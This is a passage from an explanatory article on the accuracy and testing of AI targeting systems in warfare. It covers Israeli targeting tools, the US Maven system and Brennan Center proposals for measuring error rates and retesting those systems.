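Defenders of these systems reply that targeting without them is also prone to error. The Israeli military says its tools make analysts less likely to make mistakes. One of Abraham's sources trusted "a statistical mechanism" more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. Wolf sees no intrinsic reason why a method that uses AI should misidentify more people than one that doesn't, and Just Security notes that informants and observers on the ground make mistakes too. If a machine were more accurate on the same cases, refusing to use it would lead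 to more civilian deaths.

That argument is sound in principle, but it depends on comparison with a human error rate, and no army appears to have published one for the same cases. The error share also doesn't show how many people are wrongly targeted. Abraham reports that in earlier wars, officers individually approved a few dozen senior commanders as targets. If they had chosen 50 people and been wrong about 20% of them, they would have made 10 errors. A system that is wrong about 10% of 37,000 people makes 3,700 errors. The decision to target junior militants was a human one, as the system's defenders can point out, but Abraham's sources say that the army turned to automation because it couldn't investigate so many people by hand.

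In a fair test, analysts and the system would classify the same randomly chosen cases using the same definition of a militant. The analysts would work without seeing the system's scores, because people who review mostly correct proposals tend to miss the rare wrong ones. The test would count wrong flags, misses and the number of people each method flags for attack. Even then, the reference labels would come from other analysts, so a shared mistake, such as trusting an old phone record, would go unnoticed.

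### AI targeting in 2025 and 2026

The use of AI in targeting has grown faster than public evidence about its accuracy. Brennan Center's *The Military's Use of AI, Explained* (2026) cites reports that the US military used AI to generate hundreds of target recommendations in Iran, rank them and evaluate their legality. One of the systems, Maven, combines data from satellites, drones, data brokers and social media, and includes Anthropic's language model Claude. Anthropic had asked the Pentagon not to use Claude in weapons that fire without human input or to spy on Americans. The Pentagon refused and blacklisted the company, which is challenging the blacklisting. Neither restriction would have covered target recommendations that a person approves.

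One of the few public performance figures is for identifying objects. In 2024, Maven reportedly identified tanks correctly about 60% of the time in good weather and 30% in snow. If those figures are sensitivities and the number of false alarms is constant, snow reduces precision as much as halving the number of tanks would. If 10% of the system's flags were wrong in good weather, about 18% would be wrong in snow.

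US rules on testing leave a lot of discretion. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons requires senior officials to review whether a weapon allows "appropriate levels of human judgment", and calls for testing and training to reduce failures and civilian harm. It is unclear whether the directive covers tools that only recommend targets to an analyst. A 2024 White House memorandum covers national-security AI more broadly, but lets agencies waive its safeguards if they would unacceptably impede critical operations. By the Brennan Center's account, neither document sets a maximum error rate or requires retesting when the mix of fighters and civilians changes. The Pentagon has also halved the staff of the office that oversees much of its weapons testing and ended most of its work on protecting civilians.

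The Brennan Center wants Congress to require testing before and during use. For a system that scores people, testing during use should include checking a new random sample of flagged people at fixed intervals and after any change to the cut-off, the definition of a target or the population. Comparing two samples of 300 people would give about an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 10% to 18% in the share wrongly flagged. Analysts would have to check the sampled people before any strike, while they can still correct a mistake.
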